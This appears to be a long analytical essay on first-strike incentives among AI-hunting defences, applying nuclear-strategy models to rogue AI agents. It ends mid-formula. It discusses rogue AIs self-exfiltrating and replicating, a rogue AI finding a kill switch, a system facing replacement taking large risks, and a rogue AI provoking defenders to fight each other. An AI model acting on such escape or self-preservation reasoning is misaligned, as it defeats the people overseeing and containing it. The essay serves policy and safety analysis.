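# First-strike incentives when defensive AI systems hunt dangerous AI systems

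## What AI-hunting defences are, and how they could reward striking first

An AI-hunting defence is an AI system that searches for dangerous AI systems and can isolate, disable or delete them. Modest versions monitor a single organisation's computers. Some researchers have considered much stronger ones that would pursue a dangerous system across the internet. The usual target is a rogue AI, which acts outside human control in ways its developers and users did not intend. The argument for such defences is that software can copy itself faster than people can meet to discuss a response. But if a defence works best when it strikes early, its owner has a reason to strike before the facts are clear, and anyone who might become its target has a reason to act even sooner.

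Suppose a cloud company runs such a defence, and it flags an unknown agent (an AI system that carries out long tasks by itself) on a customer's machine. Within an hour, network traffic points to copies on servers in three foreign countries. The agent may be a rogue AI, a criminal's tool, a foreign government's intrusion software, or another company's defence hunting something else. If the number of copies doubles every hour, three copies become 192 in six hours, and six hours is little time to find out who owns a program on someone else's server. The company can act on a guess, or it can wait and risk the copies spreading too widely to remove.

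Parts of this case are already real. *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported on a malicious agent that was looking for exposed language models to hijack and recruiting other agents into a cryptocurrency-mining operation. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) says there is "no single off switch" once an agent has left the machines it started on and begun to replicate. The same paper cites the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, which measured a rise in self-replication capability from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025 but saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations. According to ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026), runaway bots got onto the internet in the summer of 2026 and coordinated there in at least one instance.

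Three terms from nuclear strategy help describe the company's dilemma. Preemption means striking because one believes an attack is imminent, while prevention means striking now because one expects the other side to be more dangerous later. Deleting the agent because it seems to be minutes away from shutting down a hospital is preemption. Deleting it because the company expects thousands of copies tomorrow is prevention, which requires only a forecast, not a sign of an attack. Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side gains by striking first, even when both fear war. It depends on how much each side expects to lose by moving second rather than on goodwill, so a crisis between bitter enemies can be stable, and one between parties who both prefer peace can be unstable.

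### The ladder of defensive actions

The actions the company's defence can take strongly affect what the company could lose by waiting and what others fear from it. These actions can be ordered from least to most aggressive.

| Action | Cost if the target was harmless | What other parties have to fear |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Staff time | Little, while the defender watches only its own traffic |
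| Isolate on one's own network | An outage that the defender can reverse | Little |
| Delete on one's own network | Lost work and lost evidence | Permanent loss of a program they rely on |
| Enter other people's networks | Damage to strangers' systems, and in many countries a crime | An intrusion that looks like espionage or attack |
| Damage hardware | Long outages, possibly deaths | Loss of the means to respond |

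Defences in use in 2026 are still mostly near the bottom of this scale. Bomey and Sabin (2026) report in *The solution to the AI safety crisis is more AI* that the chip company Nvidia announced an open-source platform for monitoring AI agents and potentially quarantining them. The US Army has a task force building agents to hunt inside the Defense Department's own network. The Army's cyber commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, says in DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to 'hunt'* that humans still carry all responsibility for risk.

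The incentive to strike first is how much better a party fares by moving first than by moving second. On the two lowest rungs it is close to zero, since an owner who isolates a machine gains nothing by doing so before a neighbour isolates theirs. When a defence can delete its target, an agent that can plan, and whose aims require it to keep running, has a reason to place copies elsewhere before anyone notices it.

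Entering other people's networks further increases the advantage of striking first. The defender's access usually depends on a software flaw that the owner may repair any day, so a defender who waits may lose that access. The owner cannot tell what an intruder intends. Access that would let a defender delete a rogue AI would also let it delete the owner's own systems, so an owner who finds an intruder may reasonably act before learning its purpose. With the most forceful defences, the side that strikes first may destroy the data centres or power supply that the other side would need to respond.

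A cautious defender might escalate mainly because milder defences cannot fully remove a dangerous agent. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) discusses AI cyber-weapons that plan and carry out operations without human direction. It argues that once such an agent has dispersed, cutting one link or seizing one machine achieves little. Defenders have to find every fragment, because surviving parts can reroute and seed new copies. A company that cleans only its own servers leaves the copies elsewhere intact. Some of the defences the paper proposes do not require escalation. Honeypots, which are decoy systems, could lure parts of the agent into isolated environments where defenders can study or dismantle them. Strict separation between networks, with manual controls as a fallback, would limit the damage an agent does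 while people work out what it is.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, offers a graded plan for the most serious incidents. Class 0 covers enhanced monitoring, targeted isolation and "countermeasure AI", with disruption limited to roughly one data centre. Class 1 adds shutting down networks and denying computing power. Class 2 involves shutting down critical infrastructure such as electricity, and the authorities accept catastrophic side effects to prevent something worse. Gruetzemacher borrows this graded structure from nuclear strategy but uses it mainly to keep responses proportionate and to require higher authority for each step.

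The plan also distinguishes two ways of triggering a response. Circuit breakers are set up in advance, trigger automatically and reset quickly, like the rules that halt stock trading in a crash. They suit accidents, where the danger comes from systems interacting too fast. Escalatory measures suit adversaries. People authorise them deliberately and keep them in force until they have verified that the threat is gone. AI-hunting defences fit neither category well, because they target adversaries, which calls for deliberation, but their appeal is that they react at machine speed. A defence that deletes its target on detection, with no human check, resembles launch on warning, the nuclear posture of firing after sensors report an attack but before it lands. Gruetzemacher considers automatic triggers generally unsuitable for Class 2 because of the consequences of a false positive, except in extreme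 cases where people may no longer be able to respond.

### Digital vermin and hunter/killer AI

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a researcher at the US policy institute RAND, describes what a defence on the fourth rung might look like. He asks what the United States could do alone, at short notice and with worldwide reach, against a rogue AI spreading across the globe. He compares an electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions in space, a shutdown of the internet, and two kinds of AI tool.

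"Digital vermin", an idea Vermeer credits to his colleague Edward Geist, are self-replicating programs that would colonise computers and use up processing power, leaving little for the rogue AI wherever it has spread. Vermeer likens them to cryptojacking, the covert use of other people's machines to mine cryptocurrency, except that the calculations would be useless. The vermin would have to hack into new systems, stay there, and modify themselves well enough to survive in unfamiliar environments against an opponent trying to remove them. A kill switch to halt them after the crisis would be desirable, but Vermeer treats it as optional because stopping the rogue AI might matter more than cleaning up afterwards, and the rogue AI might find the switch and use it.

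Hunter/killer AI would spread to the systems the rogue AI has infected and remove it from them. This tool needs the same hacking ability, and it must be strong enough to disrupt, contain or eradicate an opponent that adapts and has substantial computing resources. It must also stay under human control, or at least act in accordance with human aims.

Vermeer doubts that a hunter can have both that strength and that control. A hunter that waits for permission or works within guardrails may lose to a rogue AI that does neither, while a hunter as independent as the rogue AI may win and then become dangerous itself. He introduces these programs as "tool AI", narrow systems whose agency designers have removed or restricted, but then finds that a successful hunter might need a good deal of agency.

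Vermeer reasons that if capability depends in practice on available computing power, the hunter's advantage in computing power might outweigh the handicap of staying under control. Its owners could give it whole data centres, while a rogue AI would probably have to break into one device after another against resistance. The argument is plausible for a rogue AI that has just escaped, but it weakens as the rogue AI captures larger machines, and it largely fails against a rival state's project with its own data centres. If the hunter's lead is greatest at the start and shrinks with every machine the target acquires, the best time to release the hunter is also when its owners know least about the target.

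Vermeer finds the AI tools more likely to work than the alternatives, but he calls them highly speculative, and the alternatives are weak. He estimates that covering a tenth of the Earth's land with a strong enough electromagnetic pulse would take about 150 nuclear detonations, with uncertain effects on computers inside buildings. An internet shutdown would be complicated by more than a thousand exchange points and some 600 active or planned undersea cables, and it would slow or contain a rogue AI without eradicating it. He advises preventing such a crisis and arranging international coordination before one begins.

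Vermeer's analysis has two limits as a guide to first strikes. First, he assumes the authorities have already established that the rogue AI exists and poses a likely, imminent and catastrophic danger, which the cloud company does not know. Second, he considers how foreign governments might react to a pulse attack, but not to AI tools. He warns that a pulse attack without credible signals of intent would look to other governments like a preemptive nuclear strike and could bring retaliation. His list of the risks of AI tools includes loss of control, unintended consequences and weaknesses that the rogue AI could exploit, but omits foreign governments' reactions, even though a hunter/killer AI would be breaking into computers on their territory.

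### Three contests

Who gains by striking first depends on who the opponents are, and the phrase "AI against AI" can refer to three quite different contests.

A defender has reason to act quickly against a rogue AI mainly because the AI could spread to other computers. Gruetzemacher describes a "self-exfiltration window", a short period in which a capable system has escaped human control but still depends on computers that people can identify. After this window closes, containment becomes much harder. The AI may also have reason to move early. Gruetzemacher suggests that a system that knows it will soon be replaced might take large risks. It is hard to see how the two sides could bargain, because nobody knows whether a rogue AI would believe a promise of restraint or whether anyone could rely on a promise from it. Vermeer's study does not cover deterrence or persuasion.

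When a state targets a rival state's AI project, it fears an AI that the rival controls, rather than one that has escaped control. The motive is then more often prevention than preemption, as in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal to deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. Governments can restrain one another through negotiation, inspection and retaliation, options that a defender facing a rogue AI may lack. But Dubber and Lazar argue that states will want to field autonomous cyber-weapons as soon as feasible, even without full testing, because threats to power and water supplies are useful for coercion. A weapon that strikes back automatically when a country's leadership is dead or cut off could also deter attack, especially for smaller powers without nuclear arms. Official statements already cover rivals' AI systems as well as rogue ones. The trade publication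 CyberScoop quoted a US official, Seymour, promising "a full range of counter-AI efforts", including action against adversary AI that controls or threatens citizens.

Two defensive AIs could end up fighting each other even if neither owner is hostile. Vermeer's hunter/killer AI must break into unfamiliar systems, run its own processes there and persist. A detector built to find rogue AIs would look for much the same behaviour. Suppose that two companies, or two allied governments, each release a hunter after the same rogue AI. One hunter finds the other on an infected server, classes it as hostile and starts deleting its copies. The second hunter's owners see an unknown AI destroying their defence during an emergency, and they respond. Each side's reaction confirms the other's suspicion. The two owners lack a reliable way to recognise each other's systems, and neither threats nor greater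 strength would solve that problem.

A contest with an AI can become a contest between states. If the cloud company deletes the agent from a foreign server, the government there may see an attack by the company's home state. Gruetzemacher notes that responding to a global incident will require either coordination or unilateral violations of other nations' sovereignty. The problem arose in one of RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, where a simulated committee of senior US national security officials had to advise the president on a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Establishing who or what was behind the attack was a key need, because the international response depended on it.

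### Kinds of evidence

Nobody has yet observed a large contest between AI-hunting defences and their targets, so all the evidence is indirect. Formal models show precisely when fear or expected decline makes a first strike advantageous, but their results depend on payoffs and probabilities that the modeller chooses. Records of nuclear false alarms show how real people and machines behave under extreme time pressure, but the threat was missiles, which do not copy themselves, and the known cases include only those that did not end in nuclear war. Past preventive strikes on weapons programmes involved real decisions and consequences, but they are few, their targets were mostly buildings, and no one can be certain what would have happened without them. Strategic analysis can address AI directly, but it rests on judgement, and Vermeer calls his own study preliminary. Incidents with deployed AI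 systems are the most direct evidence of how agents and automated defences behave, but they have been small compared with the scenarios that worry strategists, and outsiders often depend on the account of the company involved. Technical tests are also limited. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) reports that the literature does not yet demonstrate that defensive systems keep pace with autonomous attackers under comparable conditions, and the strongest results for preventive controls come from bounded settings. Simulated crises such as RAND's have people, and sometimes language models, make the actual choice, but the designers decide what the players can know, and the players lose nothing if they guess wrong.

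## Models in which fear of attack causes attack

Two organisations that run AI-hunting defences may attack each other even if both would prefer not to, because each fears that the other will attack out of fear. The economist Thomas Schelling described this mechanism for nuclear weapons in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a paper for RAND. He asked whether small initial chances of attack could grow through a "multiplier" effect as each side reacts to the other's fear, and whether this could happen even to people who reason correctly.

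Schelling (1980) uses a burglary to introduce the problem in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. A householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder expects him to shoot, and either belief is a reason to fire first. Schelling finds the same structure among business partners who could each run off with the joint assets, and among gang members who might inform on the others before the others silence them.

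### The strike threshold

Whether fear justifies a strike depends on how likely an attack is and how bad each kind of mistake would be. Let *a* be a side's payoff when both sides strike, *b* when it strikes and the other waits, *c* when it waits and the other strikes, and *d* when both wait. Each side prefers peace to launching a successful surprise attack, so *d* is greater than *b*. Being hit while waiting is worse than both sides striking, so *a* is greater than *c*.

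If the other side strikes with probability *p*, the average results are:

- striking: *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*
- waiting: *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*

Striking is better when *p*(*a* − *c*) > (1 − *p*)(*d* − *b*). Collecting the terms in *p* gives

*p* > (*d* − *b*) / ((*d* − *b*) + (*a* − *c*))

The right-hand side is the strike threshold, the probability of being attacked above which striking first is better. The term *d* − *b* is what a side loses by attacking an opponent who would have left it alone, and *a* − *c* is what it gains by striking when an attack was coming. Schelling states the same rule as odds, dividing the loss from mistakenly attacking by the loss from mistakenly failing to attack.

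Suppose that *a* = −40, *b* = −10, *c* = −100 and *d* = 0. Then *d* − *b* is 10, *a* − *c* is 60, and the threshold is 10/70, or about 14%. A side that puts the chance of attack at 20% does better by striking, even though it prefers peace to every other outcome.

Suppose the same side becomes better at surviving an attack, so that *c* rises from −100 to −50. The saving from striking first shrinks to 10, and the threshold rises to 10/20, or 1/2. A 20% chance of attack no longer justifies a strike, because the side loses less by waiting. Its opponent is safer too, with less reason to expect a strike made out of fear. If *c* rose to −40, being struck first would be no worse than a mutual strike, and the side would have a reason to wait unless it was certain of attack.

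Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at RAND, used a simpler version in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960). He called the threshold the "critical risk" and assumed that a first striker fares equally well whether or not the other side was about to attack. That makes *a* equal to *b*, and the formula reduces to (*d* − *b*)/(*d* − *c*). With the first set of numbers above, the critical risk is 10%. Ellsberg worried that warning systems periodically produce ambiguous signs of attack, and that a side with a low critical risk could reasonably act on them.

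### How fear spreads

Schelling's own analysis partly contradicts the burglar story. He found that fear does not build up by degrees between two rational players who both know the basic risks. In his example, peace is worth 1, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a mutual attack 0 and being surprised −0.5, so a side does better to attack if the chance that the other will attack is above 1/2. Each side also has a known chance of attacking when it should not, perhaps because its leaders are irrational or somebody launches by mistake.

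If that chance is 20% on both sides, waiting is worth 0.64 and striking 0.40, so both sides wait and the danger stays at the level of the original risks. If the chance is 80% on both sides, waiting is worth 0.04 and striking 0.10, so both attack for certain. Both also attack when the chance is 80% on one side and 20% on the other, because the more reliable side attacks in self-defence and the less reliable side, knowing this, attacks too. If the basic risk gives neither side a reason to strike, both can see this, and further reasoning about what the other side thinks adds no danger.

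The spiral returns when fear makes people more likely to attack without clearly deciding to. A nervous householder is more likely to pull the trigger, the burglar notices and becomes nervous too, and the danger grows for both. A committee can behave similarly if its members have different thresholds for attacking and the vote depends on who is in the room. Schelling also found that the spiral can arise through warning systems. A side that fears attack can set its system to require less evidence, which makes it more likely to mistake something harmless for an attack. This puts the other side at greater risk and gives it reason to do the same. Owners of AI-hunting defences would face this choice, since somebody has to decide in advance how much evidence the software needs before it deletes anything.

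Fear can also spread because nobody knows how nervous a particular opponent is. In one example, a large pool of organisations has AI-hunting defences, and any two of them may meet in a crisis. Five per cent will strike regardless of what they expect the other to do. The rest have thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. All know these proportions, but none knows an individual opponent's threshold.

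1. Everyone expects at least 5% of opponents to strike. That is enough to make organisations with thresholds below 0.05 strike as well. They are a tenth of the remaining 95%, so the total rises to 14.5%.
2. A 14.5% risk is enough for everyone with a threshold below 0.145, which brings the total to about 33%.
3. A 33% risk brings it to about 67%.
4. No threshold is above 0.5, so a 67% risk makes everyone strike.

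These rounds need not take any time, because each organisation can work through them in advance and strike at once. An equilibrium is a share of strikers that, if everyone expects it, is also the share that strikes. If everyone expects a share *x* below 0.5, the share that strikes is 0.05 + 0.95(*x*/0.5), or 0.05 + 1.9*x*, which is larger than *x*. If *x* is 0.5 or more, everyone strikes. The only equilibrium is therefore for every organisation to attack, even though 95% of them would have preferred peace.

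With thresholds spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.9, the process stops at the first step. A 5% risk is below everybody's threshold, so only the original 5% strike, as expected. Universal attack is still possible, because any shared expectation above about 73% would grow until everyone attacked, but it would take an enormous scare to raise the expectation that far from 5%.

The margin can be much thinner. If thresholds run from 0.04 to 0.54, the 5% set off universal attack. If they run from 0.06 to 0.56, an equilibrium exists in which only the 5% strike, but a rumour that pushed the expected share of attackers above about 7% would destroy it. A few very nervous organisations can therefore matter more than the average, because they respond first and their response frightens the next group.

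Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, analyse a related kind of uncertainty in a contest over territory, where each player knows its own cost of making an aggressive claim but not the other's. In their model, a larger first-mover advantage makes conflict more likely. Aggression can come from fear, with each player becoming more aggressive when it expects aggression from the other, as in Schelling's account. It can also come from a lack of fear, as in the game of chicken, where a player pushes forward because it expects the other to give way.

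The difference matters to a defender because a display of strength may restrain an opponent who expected an easy gain but provoke one who is already afraid. Baliga and Sjöström note that extremists outside a conflict can set off "fear spirals" when aggression comes from fear, but not when the contest resembles chicken. A defence that deletes a rival's systems on contact is close to a surprise attack. A hunter that enters a rival's network and stays there, leaving the owner to accept it or escalate, is closer to chicken, at least until the owner starts to fear what it will do next.

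### Weapons that invite attack

A powerful weapon that cannot survive an attack lowers the strike threshold on both sides. Ellsberg's example was a proposal to put American missiles at fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. The missiles would greatly increase the damage to the Soviet Union if the United States struck first, but they would do little to deter a well-planned Soviet attack, because Soviet missiles and bombers could destroy them without warning. The Soviet Union would therefore need to be less certain of an American attack before it preferred to strike first. The United States would also have more reason to strike first, and Soviet planners could see that. Submarines that an attacker could not find would have the opposite effect, unless they also made an American first strike much more effective.

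Schelling concluded that measures against surprise attack should protect a side's retaliatory weapons even before its people. He estimated that 200 bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 with a 10% chance of surviving. The equivalent for an AI-hunting defence is the ability to keep working, or to restore what it protects, after an attack. A very capable hunter that depends on one data centre has the same weakness as Ellsberg's missiles. Rivals have reason to fear it and can remove the threat by destroying the data centre first.

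A side can sometimes gain by giving up its own ability to attack by surprise. In one variant of Schelling's example, a reliable player faces an opponent with a 60% chance of attacking by mistake or irrationally. The reliable player would get 0.20 from striking and 0.12 from waiting, so it prefers to strike. The opponent knows this and attacks too, which leaves both with 0. If the reliable player could not achieve surprise, it would get 0.08 from waiting and 0 from striking, so both would wait and both would do better. Schelling compares this to distrustful partners who keep separate padlocks on their vault, and says that if one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

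Ordinary defensive preparations can cause the same trouble. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) defines the security dilemma as the problem that many of the ways a state makes itself safer make other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could raid other countries' coasts and cut them off from their colonies, so a German government could reasonably worry about it whatever the British intended.

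Jervis gave particular weight to the harm of trusting someone who then attacks, which is greater when *c* is low. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was hard to invade and could wait until an aggressor had made its intentions clear. Austria had strong neighbours and feared that revolutions abroad would spread, so it claimed a right to interfere in other states' internal affairs. Similarly, a company with good offline backups can wait to see what an unknown agent on its network does, but a company that could lose everything in an hour has reasons like Austria's to interfere on other people's servers.

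Jervis also asked whether attack is easier than defence, and whether states can tell the preparations for each apart. The dilemma is worst when attack is easier and the preparations look alike. Defences that only isolate machines on the owner's network are fairly easy to recognise as defensive. Hunters that enter foreign systems are hard to distinguish from offensive tools, since their access is just as useful for sabotage.

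*The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Trager, 2024) models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. Outcomes are best when defence has a strong advantage. They are worst when offence has a moderate advantage, because states must arm heavily to deter attack and any wars are long and destructive. A very large offensive advantage makes war likely, but wars tend to be quicker and smaller, so making attack easier does not always make outcomes worse. This result offers little reassurance about AI-hunting defences, because a quick contest between them could still destroy hospital records or disable a power grid, and the model covers wars between two states, not software that may spread into bystanders' computers.

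### Measuring the advantage of striking first

In the 1980s, RAND analysts tried to quantify these incentives for the American and Soviet nuclear arsenals. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) compared what each side would lose by striking first with what it might lose by waiting and risking an enemy first strike. Kent and Thaler developed the method in *First-Strike Stability* (1989). In their usage, first-strike stability exists when neither superpower perceives the other as motivated to strike first in a crisis. This is narrower than crisis stability because it covers the incentives that weapons create but not anger, confusion or accident.

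Their index is the product of two ratios, one for each side. Each ratio is the side's loss from striking first divided by its loss from being struck first. An index of 1 means that going first brings no advantage, and values near 0 mean a very large advantage. If both sides have the payoffs in the first example above, each ratio is 10/100 and the index is 0.01. With *c* at −50, each ratio is 10/50 and the index is 0.04.

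When the payoff from peace is zero, each ratio equals Ellsberg's critical risk, so a low index means that even a small risk of being attacked would justify a strike by at least one side. But the index ignores how good or bad peace is. Suppose *d* falls from 0 to −5 because a side expects to lose something even if nobody attacks. In Ellsberg's formula the critical risk falls from 10% to about 5%, while the index stays the same. The same two arsenals may therefore be much more dangerous when a side expects peace to go badly, even though the index has not changed.

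Kent and colleagues found no undue instability in the forces of their time. They also found that cutting the number of weapons would do little to improve stability and might reduce it, because the kinds of weapons and the way each side based them mattered more than the totals. Similarly, an owner's incentive to strike first probably depends less on how many hunting agents it has than on where they run, what they can reach, and whether the owner could recover from losing them.

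Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, concluded that nationwide missile defences against the other superpower would generally weaken first-strike stability. The usual explanation is that a defence too weak to stop a full attack may still stop the few missiles that survive one's own first strike, so it protects a country better if that country attacks first. Kent and Thaler thought some level of defence might handle accidental launches, unauthorised attacks and missiles from third countries without upsetting the superpower balance, but the first phase of the planned American system seemed to exceed that level.

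AI-hunting defences may have a similar middle range, in which they are strong enough to catch a rogue AI with modest resources but too weak to disable a major government's cyber forces. Vermeer's hunter/killer AI would probably be too strong for this range, because it could also help its owner weaken a rival's response to an attack.

### When leaders can back down

The strike threshold compares only striking and waiting, but leaders in a crisis can often give way instead. The political scientist Robert Powell argued that this third option changes the conclusion. In *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age* (1989), he studied games in which no player ever strikes, even though striking first brings an advantage. He identified four general conditions that together ensure this outcome, and concluded that analysts had focused too narrowly on first-strike advantages.

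With the earlier numbers, a side that strikes gets −10 if the other waits and −40 if both strike. If it could instead back down and end the crisis at once, with a payoff of −5, conceding would be better than striking however likely an attack seemed. Its opponent can work this out and so has no attack to prevent. The argument holds only if the concession ends the crisis and is less bad than a successful first strike, so it fails for a leader who expects to be attacked after conceding or who regards the concession as worse than war.

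Stability is harder to guarantee with more parties. *Stability and the lack of control* (Powell 2009) shows that a crisis among *M* nuclear superpowers is completely stable if each would need to be more than (*M* − 1)/*M* sure of war before striking. The bound is 1/2 for two powers, 2/3 for three and 9/10 for ten. Roughly, this is because only one power can be first. If war were to come, at least one of ten powers would have a 10% chance or more of starting it. That power would see at most a 90% chance of another power starting it, so if it needs to be more than 90% sure, it does not strike. A crisis that fails to meet this condition may still end peacefully. But powerful AI-hunting defences could have many more owners than there were nuclear superpowers, and few owners would need to be 90% sure of an attack before striking.

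Backing down also requires someone who can decide to do it and a way to make the decision effective. A defence that deletes its target on detection gives its owner no chance to decide. Digital vermin without a kill switch would keep spreading after their owners had changed their minds. A government that secretly places a hunter in a rival's network can withdraw it, but the rival may not learn that the hunter was there, or may not believe that it has gone.

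The model of reciprocal fear fits a rogue AI less well, because it assumes that both sides prefer mutual restraint, and a defender may intend to delete the AI whether or not it has attacked anyone. If the AI must keep running to achieve its aims, giving way means losing everything, and waiting may only delay the loss. Reassurance would not end such a conflict, because fear of being misunderstood is not its cause. These models fit best where two owners of defences, or two governments, could coexist if they were sure of not being attacked.

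### How AI-hunting defence changes the payoffs

Between such owners, AI-hunting defence could lower the threshold in two ways. Deleting software requires little of the attacker compared with firing a missile, and the victim may never learn who did it. That raises *b*, the payoff from striking while the other side waits. A strike may also destroy the victim's defence, its backups or the systems it would use to respond, which lowers *c*. The table starts from the numbers used above and changes *b*, *c* or both.

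| Case | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | Strike threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly strike, vulnerable defender | −40 | −10 | −100 | 0 | 1/7 (14%) |
| Costly strike, resilient defender | −40 | −10 | −50 | 0 | 1/2 (50%) |
| Cheap, deniable strike, vulnerable defender | −40 | −2 | −100 | 0 | 1/31 (3%) |
| Cheap, deniable strike, resilient defender | −40 | −2 | −50 | 0 | 1/6 (17%) |

In the third case, the threshold is below 5%, the share of opponents who strike regardless in the earlier example. If every other organisation had this threshold, all of them would strike. With the same weapon but more resilient defenders, a 5% risk would not be enough to prompt a strike. In this example, resilience alone restores the 50% threshold only if *c* rises further, to −42, where being struck first and a mutual strike are almost equally bad.

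If a strike had such small drawbacks and such large benefits that *b* exceeded *d*, striking would be better even against an opponent certain to wait. The situation would then be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Deniability matters here because it weakens the threat of punishment. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), makes this point about attacks on projects to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. A large bombing would be obvious, but sabotage or a cyberattack might stay covert, and a victim who cannot identify the attacker cannot credibly threaten to retaliate.

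Deniability also has a drawback for the attacker, because a victim that cannot identify its attacker may still retaliate against whoever it already suspected. Schelling mentions work by Arthur Lee Burns on "catalytic war", in which a mischievous third party provokes two others into fighting through an act that is hard to trace. A criminal group could do this by making its own intrusion look like the work of a hunter AI run by the victim's rival. So could a rogue AI, if it understood that two defenders fighting each other would have less time to hunt it.

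Software also differs from missiles in ways that may favour the side that waits. An owner can keep copies in many places, including offline, so a first strike may destroy much less than the attacker hoped. These copies would make a defender hard to disarm, just as they make a rogue AI hard to remove. They help less when the defender needs a program to run without interruption. It can restore a deleted program from a clean copy, perhaps within hours, but that may be too slow if the program was controlling a power grid.

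Two defensive AI systems hunting the same rogue AI resemble another of Schelling's examples, in which two armed watchmen patrol a dark building and each may mistake the other for a burglar. Both would be safer if they could agree to be a little slower to shoot, but the burglar in the building limits how slow either is willing to be. Two companies could benefit from such an agreement even if no government or rogue AI joined it, because each company is in danger if the other's defensive system is too quick to attack.

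### Where the models may fail

The calculations above treat each side as one decision-maker. Schelling doubted that governments behave this way, noting that the people involved in a decision differ in their values and in how they judge the enemy's intentions, and that a quick choice in a crisis may depend on who happens to be present. AI-hunting defence would divide the decision further. A company's engineers may set the conditions for deletion months before a crisis, a security officer may approve a wider search, and the government of the country it operates from may learn of it only when another government complains. An attack could then depend on the threshold of whichever person or program can act first, which may be the lowest threshold of all.

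Two-sided models can also miss the effects of alliances and bystanders. *First-Strike Stability in a Multipolar World* extends the nuclear calculations to all the major nuclear powers and every coalition they might form, and includes both offensive and defensive weapons. A similar analysis of AI-hunting defences would have to include cloud companies, because both attacker and victim may be using their computers.

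The payoffs are even harder to estimate. Bracken and Shubik (1993) found in *Crisis stability games* that the solution to a model of escalation can shift from restraint to preemption when the structure of the game or the values of the outcomes change. Cold War planners could at least count missiles and estimate how many would survive. The owner of an AI-hunting defence may not know whether it would work on a rival's systems, and testing it on them would itself be an attack.

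Leaders act on the payoffs they believe they face, even if those beliefs are wrong. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI is unlikely to make possible a first strike that reliably disarms a well-prepared nuclear power, partly because nobody could test it under real conditions and the defender could use decoys or disconnect systems. Karl Mueller replies in effect that believing such a strike is possible may be enough to cause an attack, since a government that fears its rival is close to this ability might attack to stop the rival from getting it. In the formula, a false belief that *c* has fallen from −50 to −100 lowers the strike threshold from 1/2 to 1/7, just as a real loss of resilience would. A defender that is hard to disarm therefore gains little stability if its own leaders do not know it, and boasting about what a hunter can do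 may frighten a rival whose defences would have held.

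## Models in which a growing rival cannot promise restraint

A side can have reason to strike a rival even when it is certain the rival will not attack. If the rival is growing stronger, keeping the peace today may mean accepting much worse terms later. The rival can promise not to take advantage of its strength, but nothing will hold it to that promise once it is strong. The political scientist James Fearon treated this as a commitment problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He was trying to explain why states fight when war destroys things both sides want and some peaceful division would always leave both better off.

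### Fearon's condition for preventive war

In Fearon's model, states A and B divide something worth 1 in every period. A demands a share, and B either accepts or fights. The winner of a war takes everything from then on, but each side also suffers a one-off loss from fighting, which is *c* for B. A's chance of winning is *p*₁ now and a higher *p*₂ from the next period on. A payoff one period away counts δ times as much as the same payoff today, with δ between 0 and 1.

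Once A is stronger, it will demand the largest share that B would accept instead of fighting, which is *p*₂ + *c*(1 − δ). B can foresee this. The most A can do to keep the peace now is to let B have everything in the current period, and B still prefers to fight if

δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)²

Suppose two governments with AI-hunting defences are competing for control of computing capacity. A would have a 30% chance of winning a fight this year, but new data centres will raise that to 60% next year. Let δ be 0.9, and let fighting cost B as much as two years of the whole prize, so *c* is 2. The left side is 0.54 − 0.30 = 0.24 and the right side is 0.02, so B attacks. B's totals are:

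- fighting now: a 70% chance of a prize worth 10 over time, minus the cost of 2, which makes 5
- keeping the peace: at most 1 this year, then 0.2 a year, which makes 2.8

A permanent split of 30% to A and 70% to B would be worth 3 to A and 7 to B. If war costs each side 2, fighting is worth 1 to A and 5 to B, so both would prefer the split. But next year A could demand 80% and B would give in, so B has no reason to believe that A will settle for 30%. Even a rise in A's chances of winning from 30% to 36% would make B attack.

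The cost of war matters little in this condition because it has two opposing effects on B. A costlier war makes attacking now less attractive, but it also lets A demand more later, since B will be more reluctant to resist.

Fearon stresses that the declining side fears the peace terms it would later have to accept, not a later attack. If Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia in 1990, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have gained great bargaining power over oil. B may have a motive to strike first even if it understands A's intentions and strength perfectly, so inspections that confirm A's peaceful plans would not remove that motive. Sharing the source of A's new strength might reduce it. Fearon points out that a rising state can have an incentive to give away some of its new strength, much as European powers that gained territory sometimes allowed their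 rivals compensating gains. In the example, A could give B a share of the new data centres, provided A could not easily take it back.

The historical evidence for this mechanism is suggestive. Fearon quotes the historian A.J.P. Taylor's judgement that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon is more cautious about 1914, when German leaders feared Russia's growing army but seem to have hoped that Russia would let Austria crush Serbia. Fear of decline made them more willing to risk a war that also had other causes.

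### Why cheap strikes make small changes dangerous

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) derived a simpler condition. Suppose fighting destroys a share *d* of the prize, and A's chance of winning is about to rise by Δ. If both sides care enough about the future, B fights when

Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*

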